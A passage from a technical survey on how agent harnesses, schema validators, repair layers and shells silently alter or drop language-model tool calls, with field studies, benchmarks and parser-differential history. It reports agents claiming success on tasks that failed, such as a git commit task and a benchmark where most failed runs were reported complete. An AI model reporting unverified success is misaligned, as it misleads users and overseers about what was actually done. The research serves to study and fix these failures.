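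The same thing happens in the official TypeScript toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A proposed change on GitHub includes a test of the toolkit's default behaviour. The test calls a tool whose optional arguments are userName and itemCount, but sends username and itemcount instead, with the values "test" and 42. The tool uses its fallback values and returns "none: 0" with no error flag. The proposed change would let developers choose strict validation for each tool, which would make the same call fail with "Invalid arguments".

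The official PHP toolkit also silently drops undeclared arguments, according to the README of ironmcp, an add-on that makes tools refuse them. The add-on's developers have an interest in describing the problem, but the TypeScript toolkit also drops undeclared arguments by default.

Models sometimes write wrong parameter names. In *Agent ignores tool parameter names on first call*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that ChatGPT "frequently" did so even though the schema was correctly defined. It sent categories instead of categoryIds, and a single date instead of startDate and endDate, but usually corrected the names on the second attempt. If those arguments were optional and the server dropped unknown names, the search would run without its filters and return a plausible list of results, so there would be no reason for a second attempt.

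### What libraries do with undeclared fields

Zod's ordinary objects remove undeclared fields, its strict objects raise an error, and its loose objects pass the fields on to the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the current guide to the TypeScript toolkit, uses ordinary objects in its examples. One example is a product search with an optional limit of at most 50 results. If the model sends a limit of 999, the toolkit returns an error that gives the maximum, and the tool never runs. If the model sends a limit of 3 but names the argument max, Zod removes the argument and the search returns up to 10 results. That default appears only in the tool's code, so it isn't available to the model.

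When a schema sets additionalProperties to false, Ajv normally rejects any call that contains an undeclared field. With the removeAdditional option on, Ajv silently deletes the field instead, and the call passes. A developer who reads only the schema would think that the tool rejects misspelled field names.

The removeAdditional option can also make valid objects fail. Ajv's *Modifying data during validation* gives the example of a schema that accepts an object with either a string named foo or an integer named bar, and no other fields. With the option on, an object with only bar fails because Ajv removes bar as undeclared while checking the first alternative, leaving nothing for the second. According to the page, results can depend on the order in which Ajv evaluates the parts of a schema.

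A good reason to ignore unknown fields is that older software can then keep working when a protocol gains a field. A Model Context Protocol page gives this reason for the protocol's own messages, such as the definitions that servers send to harnesses. An older program can usually do without a field from a newer version, but a misspelled argument is usually an instruction the tool needs, and the library can't tell the two apart. But the model normally receives a tool's schema along with its description, so it rarely has a good reason to send fields from another version.

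Software could also try to match a wrong name to the right one, as BAML's parser does with arguments. aisdk, a toolkit for building agents in the R programming language, does this for tool names. In aisdk's *Tests for Tool class*, a call to getCurrentWeather runs get_current_weather, and a call to get_wether runs get_weather. The first match changes only capital letters and underscores, and the same kind of change would turn dryRun into dry_run.

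The second kind picks the closest spelling, which is riskier because short words with opposite meanings can differ by one letter. For example, the tests include a tool named set_temperature. If a model called get_temperature and no such tool existed, the closest match would be set_temperature, which changes the temperature instead of reading it.

### Replacing unparseable arguments with an empty object

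If an argument's name is misspelled, the call loses only that argument. Some software, like agent-harness-rs in the previous section, replaces all the arguments with an empty object when it can't parse them.

The practice began as a sensible fix for the inconsistent ways models call tools that take no arguments. LangChain's *fix(core): Support no-args tools by defaulting args to empty dict* describes agent frameworks that omit the arguments field, which caused validation errors. AlemTuzlak (2026), in *fix(ai, ai-openai): normalize null tool input to empty object*, describes a similar problem in TanStack AI, a toolkit for web developers, where models wrote null, which failed validation and silently stopped the agent. In both cases the model wrote no arguments, so an empty object represents the call correctly.

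The fix in TanStack AI replaces any parsed input that isn't an object, not just null. If a model encoded its arguments twice, the parsed input would be a string containing a complete call, and the fix would discard the whole call.

aisdk does the same with text that it can't parse. aisdk's *parse_tool_arguments* (2026) lists five steps, the last of which is "Graceful degradation to empty args on failure". The tests show the consequences. A tool with one optional argument receives the text of an empty object, an empty string, null, and a single opening brace. It runs every time with no arguments. In another test, a similar tool receives the single brace and returns "success".

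According to a comment in the tests, GLM-4 writes a single opening brace for an empty object, so the substitution is correct for that model. But a call cut off after its first character is also a single opening brace, and only a flag from the provider that the output was truncated could distinguish the two.

In another aisdk test, the tool takes a name and a value, but the call is truncated after the name. aisdk adds the missing brace, the tool's code falls back to 0 for the value, and the test expects the result "test 0". If the value were an age limit for deleting files, the tool would again delete all of them.

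In a constructed example, a tool named clear_cache has a single optional argument, region, whose default is "all", so an empty object is a valid call. The model writes this:

```text
{"region": eu-west}
```

The missing quotation marks make the text invalid. If the harness substitutes an empty object, the tool clears the cache in every region and reports success.

*Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a developer's post in the support forum of the voice-agent platform Vapi, describes a call that lost its arguments in a live system. The agent called a function with nine arguments, but its 250-token output limit cut the call off in the middle. According to the developer, none of the arguments reached the function and the call failed with an error. Fortunately, the error led the developer to the cause.

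A parser can instead record the failure. One Rust library, whose source code is on docs.rs, reserves a special name for arguments that the provider layer couldn't parse. Later components still receive an object, as required, but the name distinguishes a failed parse from an empty call.

### How common are defaults and open schemas?

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed the schemas of 5,778 tools from the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and from six official reference servers. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level, so a call to any of these tools would pass validation even if an optional argument was misspelled. Some servers may check arguments more strictly in their code than in their published schemas, but the researchers ran no server code, so they can't tell how many do.

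About 11% of the tools, spread over 60% of the servers, declared at least one default value. To find schemas whose results depend on the software that reads them, the researchers checked each of the 4,693 distinct schemas with two validators under two versions of JSON Schema. They also compared a call that omitted the arguments with defaults to the same call after the defaults were filled in. The results differed for 558 schemas (11.9%). In 17 cases, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. In the other 541, the tool received different arguments depending on whether any component filled in the defaults.

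These figures count schemas that permit a difference, which is often harmless. If the schema's default for limit is 10 and the tool's code also uses 10 when limit is missing, the action is the same either way. The action can change when the two defaults differ, for example after a developer changes one and forgets the other. Nobody appears to have measured in the field how often that happens, or how often agents lose an argument that the model wrote.

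To measure how often models rely on defaults, the researchers also had six commercial models each make 40 calls to a tool with an optional argument that had a default. Five of the six left the argument out of all 40 calls. GPT-5.4 mini left out another optional argument in 31 of 40 calls. In OpenAI's strict mode, every call was complete.

That fits the argument in tianpan.co's blog post *The Tool Default Argument Is a Policy Decision in Disguise* (2026). According to the post, a model fills in only the arguments that matter for the immediate task, so the default is "the production behavior" and not a fallback for rare cases. The post offers no data, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used only a few artificial tools, so the true rate for deployed agents could be quite different.

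The schema allows the model to omit an argument, but omitting it hides errors. A server that receives a call without dry_run can't tell whether the model left it out or some component dropped it. If models always wrote every argument, as they did in OpenAI's strict mode, a missing one would be a sign that it had been lost on the way to the server. This would help only if the server rejected the call, because filling in the default would hide the loss again.

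### Which defaults are safe?

Default values keep calls short, which saves tokens and gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If a search tool had 15 required arguments, the model would have to supply all of them in every call, even though most of the values would be the same each time. Defaults also let a developer add an argument without breaking older clients, because calls that omit it still work.

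Safety depends on what happens when the model wrote a value and the software lost it. A default is safe if the resulting action does no more than the call asked for, or if it is easy to undo. The following arguments are constructed examples:

| Argument | Default | What happens if the value is lost |
|---|---|---|
| dry_run, for a deletion | true | The tool lists files, and the agent can call it again |
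| dry_run, for a deletion | false | The tool deletes files that the agent wanted to list |
| overwrite, for a copy | false | The tool refuses to replace an existing file |
| older_than_days, for a deletion | 0 | The tool deletes files of any age |
| region, for clearing a cache | "all" | The tool clears every region |
| limit, for a search | 10 | The agent gets a shorter or longer list than it asked for |

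For a switch such as dry_run or overwrite, the developer can make the more cautious setting the default. Filters such as older_than_days and region are harder, because omitting one widens the action. A longer default age would reduce the damage, but a call that specified an even greater age would still delete too much if that value were lost. For destructive tools, requiring the filter is better, because a call without it then fails. To select every file, the model can set older_than_days to 0.

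When a validator fills in defaults, marking an argument as required catches an omission only if the argument has no default. In an example from Ajv, the schema requires an argument named bar and also gives it a default. If a call omits bar and the option for defaults is on, Ajv inserts the default and then reports that the call is valid. Another setting of that option also replaces null and empty strings with the default, so a call meant to clear a description with an empty string would fill it with the default text instead.

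Refusing undeclared fields solves the dryRun case more directly, because the error message can identify the field the model got wrong. For tools that take no arguments, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object. In the survey by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, however, even the official reference servers published open schemas.

A cautious default can still cause a silent change. Suppose that dry_run defaults to true and the model writes "dryRun": false to delete some files. The parser ignores the unrecognized key, so the tool lists the files and deletes nothing. If the agent takes the list as confirmation, it tells the user that the disk has been cleaned, and the disk continues to fill up. The files still exist, so the agent can correct the mistake once someone notices it.

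## How often does an agent run something other than the call the model wrote?

Most of the changed calls described so far are constructed examples. The best field evidence on how often calls change comes from shell commands. Yang and colleagues replayed 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued for six developers on Windows, and 1,199 of them (2.5%) reached the receiving program as a different action. On Linux, every command that a harness passed to the shell as an argument arrived intact.

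These commands changed because other programs parsed them again after the harness had accepted the call. No published study appears to measure how often repair, coercion or default values change a tool call in real use.

### How the replay worked

The commands came from 261 sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, at one company over 11 weeks. The agents used two shells, Git Bash (which runs Linux-style commands on Windows) and Windows PowerShell 5.1.

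Rerunning a recorded command could delete files, and the result might differ because the folder has changed since. Yang and colleagues therefore started each shell the way the harness does, but replaced the program that would execute the command with one that only reports what it received. For Bash, they used a startup file that Bash reads before it executes anything. By then the command has already passed through the harness's wrapper, so any damage from the wrapper is visible.

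They then used the receiving program's own parser to parse both the text the agent sent and the text that arrived. They counted a call as changed only if the parsed actions differed, not just the characters. In Bash, for example, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. In a sample of 115 pairs labelled by two people, comparing strings wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs as changed, while comparing parsed actions matched the labels on all 115.

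Of the five hops on a command's path, the harnesses in the study changed calls at the middle three: the wrapper, the shell and the process interface. The paper describes four mechanisms:

- Quote consumption: a second parse removes quotation marks that belong to the command.
- Re-expansion: a program replaces text that the model meant literally, such as %PATH%, with the value it stands for.
- Truncation: the end of the command disappears. Git Bash cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 characters, and cmd.exe, the older Windows command prompt, stops at the first line break.
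- Arity change: the program receives more or fewer arguments than the call contained.

The component of Git Bash that cuts long arguments also merges pairs of backslashes, which was the most common change in the replay.

### A worked example

In this constructed example, an agent writes a short Python script and runs it to count how often the word "error" occurs in a log:

```bash
cat > count.py <<'EOF'
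import re
log = open("app.log").read()
print(len(re.findall("\\berror\\b", log)))
EOF
python count.py
```

The command is correct. Inside a Python string, two backslashes stand for one, so the search library receives `\berror\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word.

If Git Bash merges each pair on the way in, the third line of the saved script becomes:

```python
print(len(re.findall("\berror\b", log)))
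```

This is still valid Python, but a single backslash followed by b stands for the backspace character. The script searches for "error" between two backspaces, finds no match, prints 0 and exits normally. The agent would probably tell the user that the log contains no errors.

### How many calls changed

Most shell commands, such as `git status`, contain nothing that these mechanisms could alter, so Yang and colleagues report most rates for "exposed" calls. A Bash call is exposed if it is at least 1,000 characters long or contains a pair of backslashes or a heredoc (a block of several lines like the script above). A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts a separate program with an argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or a space.

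| Calls | Number | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash on Windows, exposed | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) |
| Claude Code, PowerShell, exposed | 2,407 | 125 (5.2%) |
| Codex, PowerShell, exposed | 2,084 | 172 (8.3%) |
| All exposed calls at the company | 11,982 | 1,199 (10.0%) |
| Two outside developers, Windows, exposed | 657 | 7 (1.1%) |
| Nine developers on Linux, all calls | 4,012 | 0 |
| Outside Codex sessions on Linux, all calls | 161,214 | 0 |

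With Git Bash, the rate was 67% for calls that contained a pair of backslashes and 100% for calls of at least 8,000 characters.

Many of the changes were silent. Of the 902 changed Bash calls, 663 ran with merged backslashes, and 535 of those (80.7%) produced no error. Another 11 ran with their ends cut off and failed with an error. The remaining 228 never ran in their changed form, because the researchers' fix was already active or, in one case, Claude Code's approval check stopped the call. In the PowerShell calls, 196 of the 297 changes removed a double quote from inside a value.

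The 10% rate may not apply to other companies. All the main data came from six developers at one firm, and the rate for the two outside developers was about a tenth as high. The rate depends heavily on what people ask their agents to write, since projects full of Windows paths and regular expressions produce many more backslashes.

On the other hand, the replay undercounts the changes at this company because it used the shortest version of the wrapper text that Claude Code adds around each command. In 231 other calls, the longer wrapper used in the real session pushed the command over the length limit or damaged it in some other way. Including these calls would raise the total to 1,430, about 3% of all shell calls.

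### Why the Linux commands arrived intact

A Linux program receives its arguments as a list, so a harness can pass a whole command to Bash as one item, and it arrives unsplit with its quotation marks intact. A Windows program receives a single line of text and has to split it into arguments itself, and programs differ in how they treat quotation marks and backslashes.

Some Linux harnesses do change commands. Terminus-2, a harness for the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, types commands into an interactive Bash session as a person would, so a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can call up an earlier command. Yang and colleagues examined 4,434 public runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness and found 245 batches of keystrokes with a tab or a risky exclamation mark, of which 186 changed.

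Like shells, MCP servers can change a call, and 10 of the 22 tested did. A server that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a slash. When a call named the file "a:b", a file server on Windows wrote to a hidden part of a file named "a". Both servers reported success.

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much damage one extra parser can do. They gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact line of text to a file, and ran each command twice. They first ran it as written, then placed it between double quotes inside another Bash command without escaping it, as can happen when an agent sends a command to a remote machine.

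Suppose a model writes this command (a constructed example):

```bash
grep "connection lost" app.log
```

After the wrapping, the shell receives:

```bash
bash -c "grep "connection lost" app.log"
```

The quotation mark before "connection" now ends the outer string. Bash runs `grep connection` without the log file's name, so grep searches standard input instead of the log.

Across eight model configurations, the extra parser lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points. The rate fell by 29 to 57 points even on the 14 tasks with harmless text, because models often use double quotes in ordinary commands. In a similar test with a JSON string instead of a shell command, the rate fell by 52 to 66 points when the software inserted the text without escaping it, and did not fall when the software escaped it correctly. These figures don't measure how often such paths occur in practice, and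 Li and colleagues make no claim about that.

### What data exist on repair?

The closest field data on repair come from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. In *Response Healing*, Atallah (2025) reports the share of replies that parsed as JSON before and after the company's repair software processed them. For DeepSeek V3.1, the share rose from 82.54% to 97.39% of 196,000 replies, so about 29,000 replies parsed only because software had altered them. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 99.61% to 99.92% of 1.62 million replies.

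These replies were data that an application had requested in JSON, not tool calls. Atallah writes that tool calls have "very few structural JSON issues" but often violate their schemas, and gives no figures for either. The results also count a reply as a success whenever it parses, so a reply that stopped in the middle of a number would count as a resolved defect if the repair layer closed it there. OpenRouter was launching the feature and had no reason to look for harmful repairs.

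*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a related count from a hide-and-seek game for language models, in which the harness repaired 24 of 5,000 decisions (about 0.5%) by a Qwen model. The harness accepted a repair only if the malformed text contained exactly one complete action, so it never had to guess a missing value. These repairs were unusually safe, and a looser repair layer would have altered more decisions.

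*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a system that included software to rename arguments, convert types and unwrap nested JSON. For instance, the software renamed "expression" to "math_expression", the name a tool required. The full system raised scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by 14.2 points, while changes to the prompt alone added 5.8. These gains support the developers who want lenient parsing. But the rules were designed around recurring mistakes on a benchmark with known answers, and the score doesn't show how often they would turn an incorrect call into a plausible one elsewhere.

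Calls can also get lost before any repair. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) re-parsed 4,254 recorded first replies to find out why servers had missed tool calls. Every missed call used a format that the server's parser wasn't built to accept. Losing a call is a different failure from changing one, because no action runs.

To measure silent changes from repair, someone would have to record and compare the model's raw output and the executed action in many real sessions. Even then, truncated calls would remain uncertain.

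### What agents do after a changed call

When a changed command fails, the error usually refers to the agent's text, so the agent starts correcting text that was right. In the company's sessions, 426 calls failed with a parse error from Bash or Python. Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the path between the model and the interpreter, mostly to commands that had been cut off, and only 84 to the model. The other 36 came from another program that the command had started.

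The agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after further attempts and never retried the other 114. A call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as one that worked the first time.

The same paper includes a controlled test of this behaviour, in which an agent had to fix a program and run a test file named "test_app (v2) & more.py". Thirteen of the 15 models put the name in quotation marks, which is correct in PowerShell. The way the harness started PowerShell removed the marks, and PowerShell then reported an error about the ampersand. The first command failed in all 45 runs, including those of the two models that had not quoted the name.

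A change that produces no error is worse, because the agent has no reason to check. In another task, 13 models had to save their work in git, a version-control program, with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent claimed success although the task had failed.

On the benchmark built from the changes seen in real use, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as completed. This rate doesn't apply to everyday work, because the researchers selected tasks that trigger changes and the four models were open-weight or mid-range, three of them from 2024. Some of the 949 runs also failed for other reasons. Still, the same problem appeared on the git task in a wider set of models.

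Exit codes help explain these false reports. A command-line program returns zero when it finishes without an error, and agents often treat that as proof of success. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 23% to 47% of the failed runs returned zero but left the wrong text, files or settings behind. If the first call in a chain looks up the wrong record, every later call can also arrive exactly as written and still lead to a wrong answer.

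An agent that sees something is wrong can still get stuck if the feedback doesn't explain the problem. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of agents that build financial models, describes a shell call that hit the 16,384-token output limit. The tool received an empty command and returned the placeholder "<empty command>". The model then repeated the same oversized call for about 16 turns, until the provider rejected the whole conversation. The researchers counted the oversized call as the model's mistake, but replaced the placeholder with a message naming the likely cause.

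### When the model gets the blame

A developer who investigates a failed run normally reads the log, which contains the model's call and the tool's result but not the text that reached the shell. If a correct command returns a syntax error, the obvious conclusion is that the model wrote bad syntax.

Automated judges can also wrongly attribute path failures to the agent's model. Yang and colleagues took 102 failures from the company's sessions on which two human annotators agreed about the cause. The path had caused 56 of them. A published method that gives a language model the whole log and asks for the cause attributed 97 failures to the agent's model and none to the path. A version that goes through the log step by step identified 29 of the 56 path failures, but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to the path. The replay method identified 54 path failures and wrongly attributed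 one other failure to the path.

The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and a current model might handle the quirks of Windows shells better. But it would still have to infer what happened, because the log omits the evidence. The sample also contains only failures with visible errors, and the researchers chose it to cover each type of cause, so 56 of 102 isn't the real share of path failures. The figure of 306 of 426 parse errors is a better guide to that share, at least for this company.

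Similar mistakes affect comparisons between models. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) tried to measure how reliably small models write tool calls. Ollama, a program for running models locally, rejected every request with tools for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, so the models never ran. The harness discarded the type of error and saved a generic failure message as if the model had written it. Anyone scoring the models from the log would have given both 0%. When the researchers sent the same request through another program, llama.cpp, both models replied.

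*AgentLens* (2026), a system for reviewing the work of coding agents, gave Kimi K2.6 a mean score of 0.24 for its tool calls. In 20 of 21 reviews, the arguments failed to parse or match the schema, usually because of an extra layer of nesting. The paper attributes this to a bug in OpenRouter's tool parser, not the model's ability.

The way arguments are delivered can even reverse the ranking of two models. With arguments delivered directly as JSON, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more of the 135 multi-step questions in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues than Hermes-3 did. When the same questions went through one of the PowerShell paths, Hermes-3 answered two more than Qwen2.5-72B. A company that chose its model from the second result would get the one less affected by PowerShell's treatment of quotation marks.

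### Delivering the call intact or refusing it

Yang and colleagues built INTACT, a tool that stops the path from changing calls. They describe this as a repair, but unlike a repair layer, INTACT doesn't need to guess, because it starts from a call whose meaning is already clear and tries to deliver that meaning unchanged.

INTACT sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse, because adding more quotation marks or backslashes often just moves the problem to the next parser. With Claude Code and Git Bash, it saves the command to a file and has the shell read the file. With PowerShell, it encodes the script as plain letters and digits where the wrapper would otherwise damage it. It also rewrites arguments for the program that will receive them, so `print("hi")` becomes `print(\"hi\")`, which the program decodes to the original text.

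If no channel can carry the call, INTACT refuses it and reports what did not run, with the reason. This happens with multi-line commands under cmd.exe, which stops at the first line break. Without the refusal, Qwen Code, another coding agent, ran 30 of 31 such commands as an empty program.

To test whether the path had caused the failures, the researchers repeated recorded benchmark runs, keeping the model's actions fixed but repairing the faulty hop. Of 173 failures that contained a changed call, 137 (79.2%) became successes, while none of the 187 failures without a changed call did. This is strong evidence that the faulty hop caused those 137 failures, because the repair was the only difference between the runs.

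One PowerShell path damaged commands at two points, the wrapper and the process interface. Repairing both fixed 69 failures. Repairing only the wrapper fixed 31 of them, and repairing only the process interface fixed none. The process interface's role in the other 38 became visible only once the wrapper worked, so a developer who tests one fix at a time could wrongly conclude that the process interface was harmless.

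During the last three weeks of the company's sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 Bash calls. None of them changed, though 227 would have without it. It added a median of 4 milliseconds per call. The researchers supply the technique for a commercial product, so they have an interest in its success, but they have released the Claude Code version for others to test.

The two main studies seem to disagree on whether a simpler fix works, which is to tell the model about the path its commands take and let it adapt. Li and colleagues added one sentence explaining that the command would run inside another Bash command. Six of eight configurations then regained 30 to 61 points, and GPT-5.6-sol almost returned to its original score. Yang and colleagues tried a similar description with older models, and one of them fell from 50 successful tasks to 36 because it began joining commands with a symbol that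 PowerShell 5.1 rejects. Showing the agent both the sent and the received text did not help significantly either.

The difference is probably due to the models. The six configurations that benefited were all from the GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini families, while Qwen3.5-27B and the small Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gained nothing. But when Li and colleagues ran even the strong models' adapted commands without the extra parser, success fell by 29 to 64 points compared with ordinary commands. Describing the path therefore helps only while the description is accurate. Correct escaping by the harness restored the original outcome in all 448 test cases, whichever model had written the command.

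### What bug reports add

Bug reports cover more kinds of failure than the shell replay, including malformed calls. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, collected 32,373 reports from the public trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They kept only bugs that appear when a harness mishandles a model's reply, which left 255 after filtering and about 300 hours of manual work.

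The largest group, 108 bugs, consisted of silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without a warning. That number is easy to misread as a count of silently changed calls. The paper also sorts the bugs by the model behaviour that triggered them, and most of the silent errors have little to do with parsing:

| Trigger | Bugs | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
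| The model ignores an instruction | 67 | 54 |
| A tool argument has an unexpected value or type, or the harness can't handle it | 62 | 9 |
| The output doesn't match the format the parser expects | 49 | 19 |
| The harness can't manage a valid action | 23 | 1 |
| The model invents a fact or an action | 20 | 18 |
| The reply is empty | 12 | 3 |
| The conversation is too long | 11 | 4 |
| The model uses a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | 0 |

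Three of these triggers concern malformed calls or wrong arguments: unexpected arguments, mismatched formats and nonexistent names. Together they account for 122 bugs, 28 of them silent. Those 28 can't all be counted as silent changes, because the study records what the user saw, not whether the executed action differed from the call.

CrewAI issue 668 is a typical case of a bad tool argument. In CrewAI, several agents work together, and one of them called a tool named ask_question without naming the coworker to ask. The harness filled in None, Python's empty value, and ran the tool. The tool crashed when it tried to read None as text, and the user saw only the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". This counts as an error in the output, not a silent error. If the tool had treated None as "any coworker", the question would have gone to an agent the model had not chosen,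 and nobody would have seen an error.

In Gemini CLI issue 3037, a user reported that words had disappeared from a commit message, even though the model's call was valid. The words were in backticks, and the harness passed the message to git through a shell, which runs text between backticks as a command and replaces it with the output. Yang and colleagues measured this same kind of re-parsing.

The same model behaviour led to different symptoms in different harnesses. When an argument was wrong, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 bugs). Gemini CLI most often returned the error to the model, which then got stuck in a retry loop (13 of 29), and CrewAI mostly displayed the raw error (5 of 7). So a developer can turn one symptom into another by changing only how the harness reacts.

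#### Who should fix these bugs?

Users wanted the harness changed in 168 of the 255 cases, where they either wrote a fix for it or complained about it. Developers accepted a fix to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 cases they joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged, and in the other 38 no developer replied. Developers merged 43 of the 114 fixes that users wrote.

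Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file, and in Codex issue 5807 the user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying a change. An OpenAI developer disagreed, saying that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

Only 19 of the 255 bugs were direct conflicts of this kind, and only 6 of those involved malformed calls or wrong arguments. Developers seem fairly willing to change the harness for those bugs, since the bugs account for 45 of the 62 merged fixes. Some fixes check arguments before running the tool. Gemini CLI, for example, began to reject file-reading calls that lacked a path. Others make the parser more lenient. LangChain now removes a stray "SQLQuery:" label before it runs a database query, and it accepts "Not relevant (NO)" where it used to require a plain yes or no. Both changes look harmless, but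 they show how repair layers grow as developers respond to individual bug reports.

#### Limits of issue trackers

None of these numbers can be converted into a rate per call, because a tracker records only complaints. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) has the same limitation, though its sample is larger. Of the more than 3,800 bugs it covers in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, 37.6% affected tool invocation and 25% affected command execution. These shares show where users run into trouble, but a tool invocation bug can be anything from a wrong setting to a changed argument.

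Chen and colleagues' sample also favours bugs that attract attention. To be included, a report from Codex or Gemini CLI needed a linked code change or comments from at least three other people, and the requirements for the two frameworks were different. Crashes easily meet such a test. The most discussed bug in the study, with 81 comments, was a LangChain parser that stopped with an error when a model replied in ordinary prose.

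Users are much less likely to report silent changes in a bug tracker, because they must notice that something went wrong and then suspect the software. A misspelled argument such as dryRun would count as a nonexistent name, and none of the 11 bugs in that group was silent. Users probably seldom notice when a harness drops such arguments. Harnesses may instead rarely drop them without an error, but this is less likely because the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit does so by default.

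## What happens when two components read the same call differently?

A tool call can go wrong even if no component alters its text. The provider's software, the harness, the approval check and the executor may each parse the call in turn, and two of them may interpret the same text differently. Security researchers call this a parser differential. Engineers had this problem long before language models wrote tool calls, and the debate about it starts with old advice on accepting faulty input.

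### The robustness principle

In 1980, Jon Postel wrote in a specification of the Internet Protocol that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's Law. In 1996, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, restated it and added that a program in doubt should normally discard faulty input without returning an error.

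The IAB has since published a critique of the robustness principle, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413). In it, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) distinguish robustness to software bugs, to attacks, and to messages that the specification did not prepare for. They consider the first two essential and object mainly to the third. Some people take the principle to mean that a program should process a faulty message "according to the inferred intent of the sender". A repair layer does this when it closes a truncated path and lets the tool run.

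Postel's advice had the narrower purpose of keeping programs working together while the specification was still imperfect. In the sentence before it, he conceded that people might interpret the specification differently. Thomson and Schinazi accept that leniency suits the early phase of a system, but they object to its later effects. If receiving programs silently accept a mistake, the developer of the sending program never hears about it. Others copy the mistake or come to rely on it, and every new receiving program has to tolerate it too.

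A bug can become permanent when other software adapts to it. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a client's opening message can list optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty, so client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

According to Thomson and Schinazi, a protocol tends towards one of two stable states. In one, most programs are strict, so a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. In the other, most programs are lenient, so the faulty program works and the next developer has to write a lenient program too.

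Lenient parsing could become the norm for tool calls. Claude Code drops arguments with unexpected names, while Pi rejected edits because the model had added fields that were not in the schema. A model tested mainly in the lenient harness could keep adding such fields without anyone noticing, and the strict harness would then appear to be at fault for rejecting them.

The IAB's approval of the critique was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that it applied in every situation. The critique also assumes that developers can update their programs. Agent developers release new versions often, so they can correct a parser quickly, but most can't correct the model because another company owns it.

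### Leniency with fixed rules

Lenient parsing causes much less trouble when a standard defines how to handle faulty input. HTML, the language of web pages, is the best-known example. Many people who write it are not programmers, and they make mistakes such as leaving out a closing tag. The HTML standard defines how browsers should interpret those mistakes, so different browsers build the same page from the same faulty text.

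Thomson and Schinazi don't count defined error handling as an application of the robustness principle. Programs with defined error handling agree because they follow the same rules, whereas programs that rely on the robustness principle agree only if their developers happen to make compatible guesses.

The standard for BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a network to reset the whole session after an invalid message. Many implementations kept the session open instead, and often treated the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard documented this practice and set precise rules for each kind of error.

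A parser may accept invalid JSON, but the JSON standards don't define what the invalid text means. AtomCode and rsclaw, two of the agents discussed in the section on repair, can turn the same badly escaped Windows path into different paths without violating Bray's standard.

Shared repair rules would remove that difference, but they couldn't recover the missing end of a truncated call. A wrong repair can also do more harm in a harness, where it may delete files, than in a browser, where it may misplace a paragraph.

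### Checking the whole input before acting

Language-theoretic security, an approach to computer security, rejects leniency altogether. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out its principles in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013). They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of texts defined by a precise grammar. The program should check that the whole input belongs to this language before acting on any part of it, and reject any input that doesn't.

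They also want formats to be as simple as possible, partly because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether the two describe the same language. Context-free grammars are a common class of grammar that allows nested structures. If a format needs their full power, developers have no general method for proving that two parsers of it agree.

A harness that followed this approach would reject every truncated set of arguments, but it could still have parser differentials, where two parsers accept the same text as valid but build different data from it.

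### Two parsers in one database

Two components read the same data differently in CouchDB, a database that used one JSON parser written in Erlang and another in JavaScript. As Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) explains, each user's record includes a list of roles, which determine what the user may do. Users are not supposed to give themselves roles, but if a record contained the name "roles" twice, the check that ran when someone saved the record used the second list, while later permission checks used the first, so an ordinary user could become an administrator.

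Each parser had an acceptable rule for repeated names, so testing either one alone would have revealed no problem. The developers fixed the vulnerability by changing the Erlang parser to keep the last copy, as the JavaScript parser did. They could do this because they controlled both parsers, but in an agent, the approval check and the executor often come from different companies.

HTTP request smuggling is an older problem of the same kind. Web requests often pass through an intermediary server, which sends many of them one after another over a single connection. If the intermediary and the server behind it determine the end of a request differently, the second server may treat the last part of that request as the start of another. It then handles a request that the intermediary did not identify as separate and so could not filter.

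### Why JSON permits repeated names

Bray's JSON standard, RFC 8259, contains the sentence "The names within an object SHOULD be unique." In internet standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an object that repeats a name, such as `{"a": 1, "a": 2}`, is valid JSON. RFC 8259 describes the behaviour of software that receives such an object as "unpredictable". Many programs report only the last value, some report an error, and others return both values.

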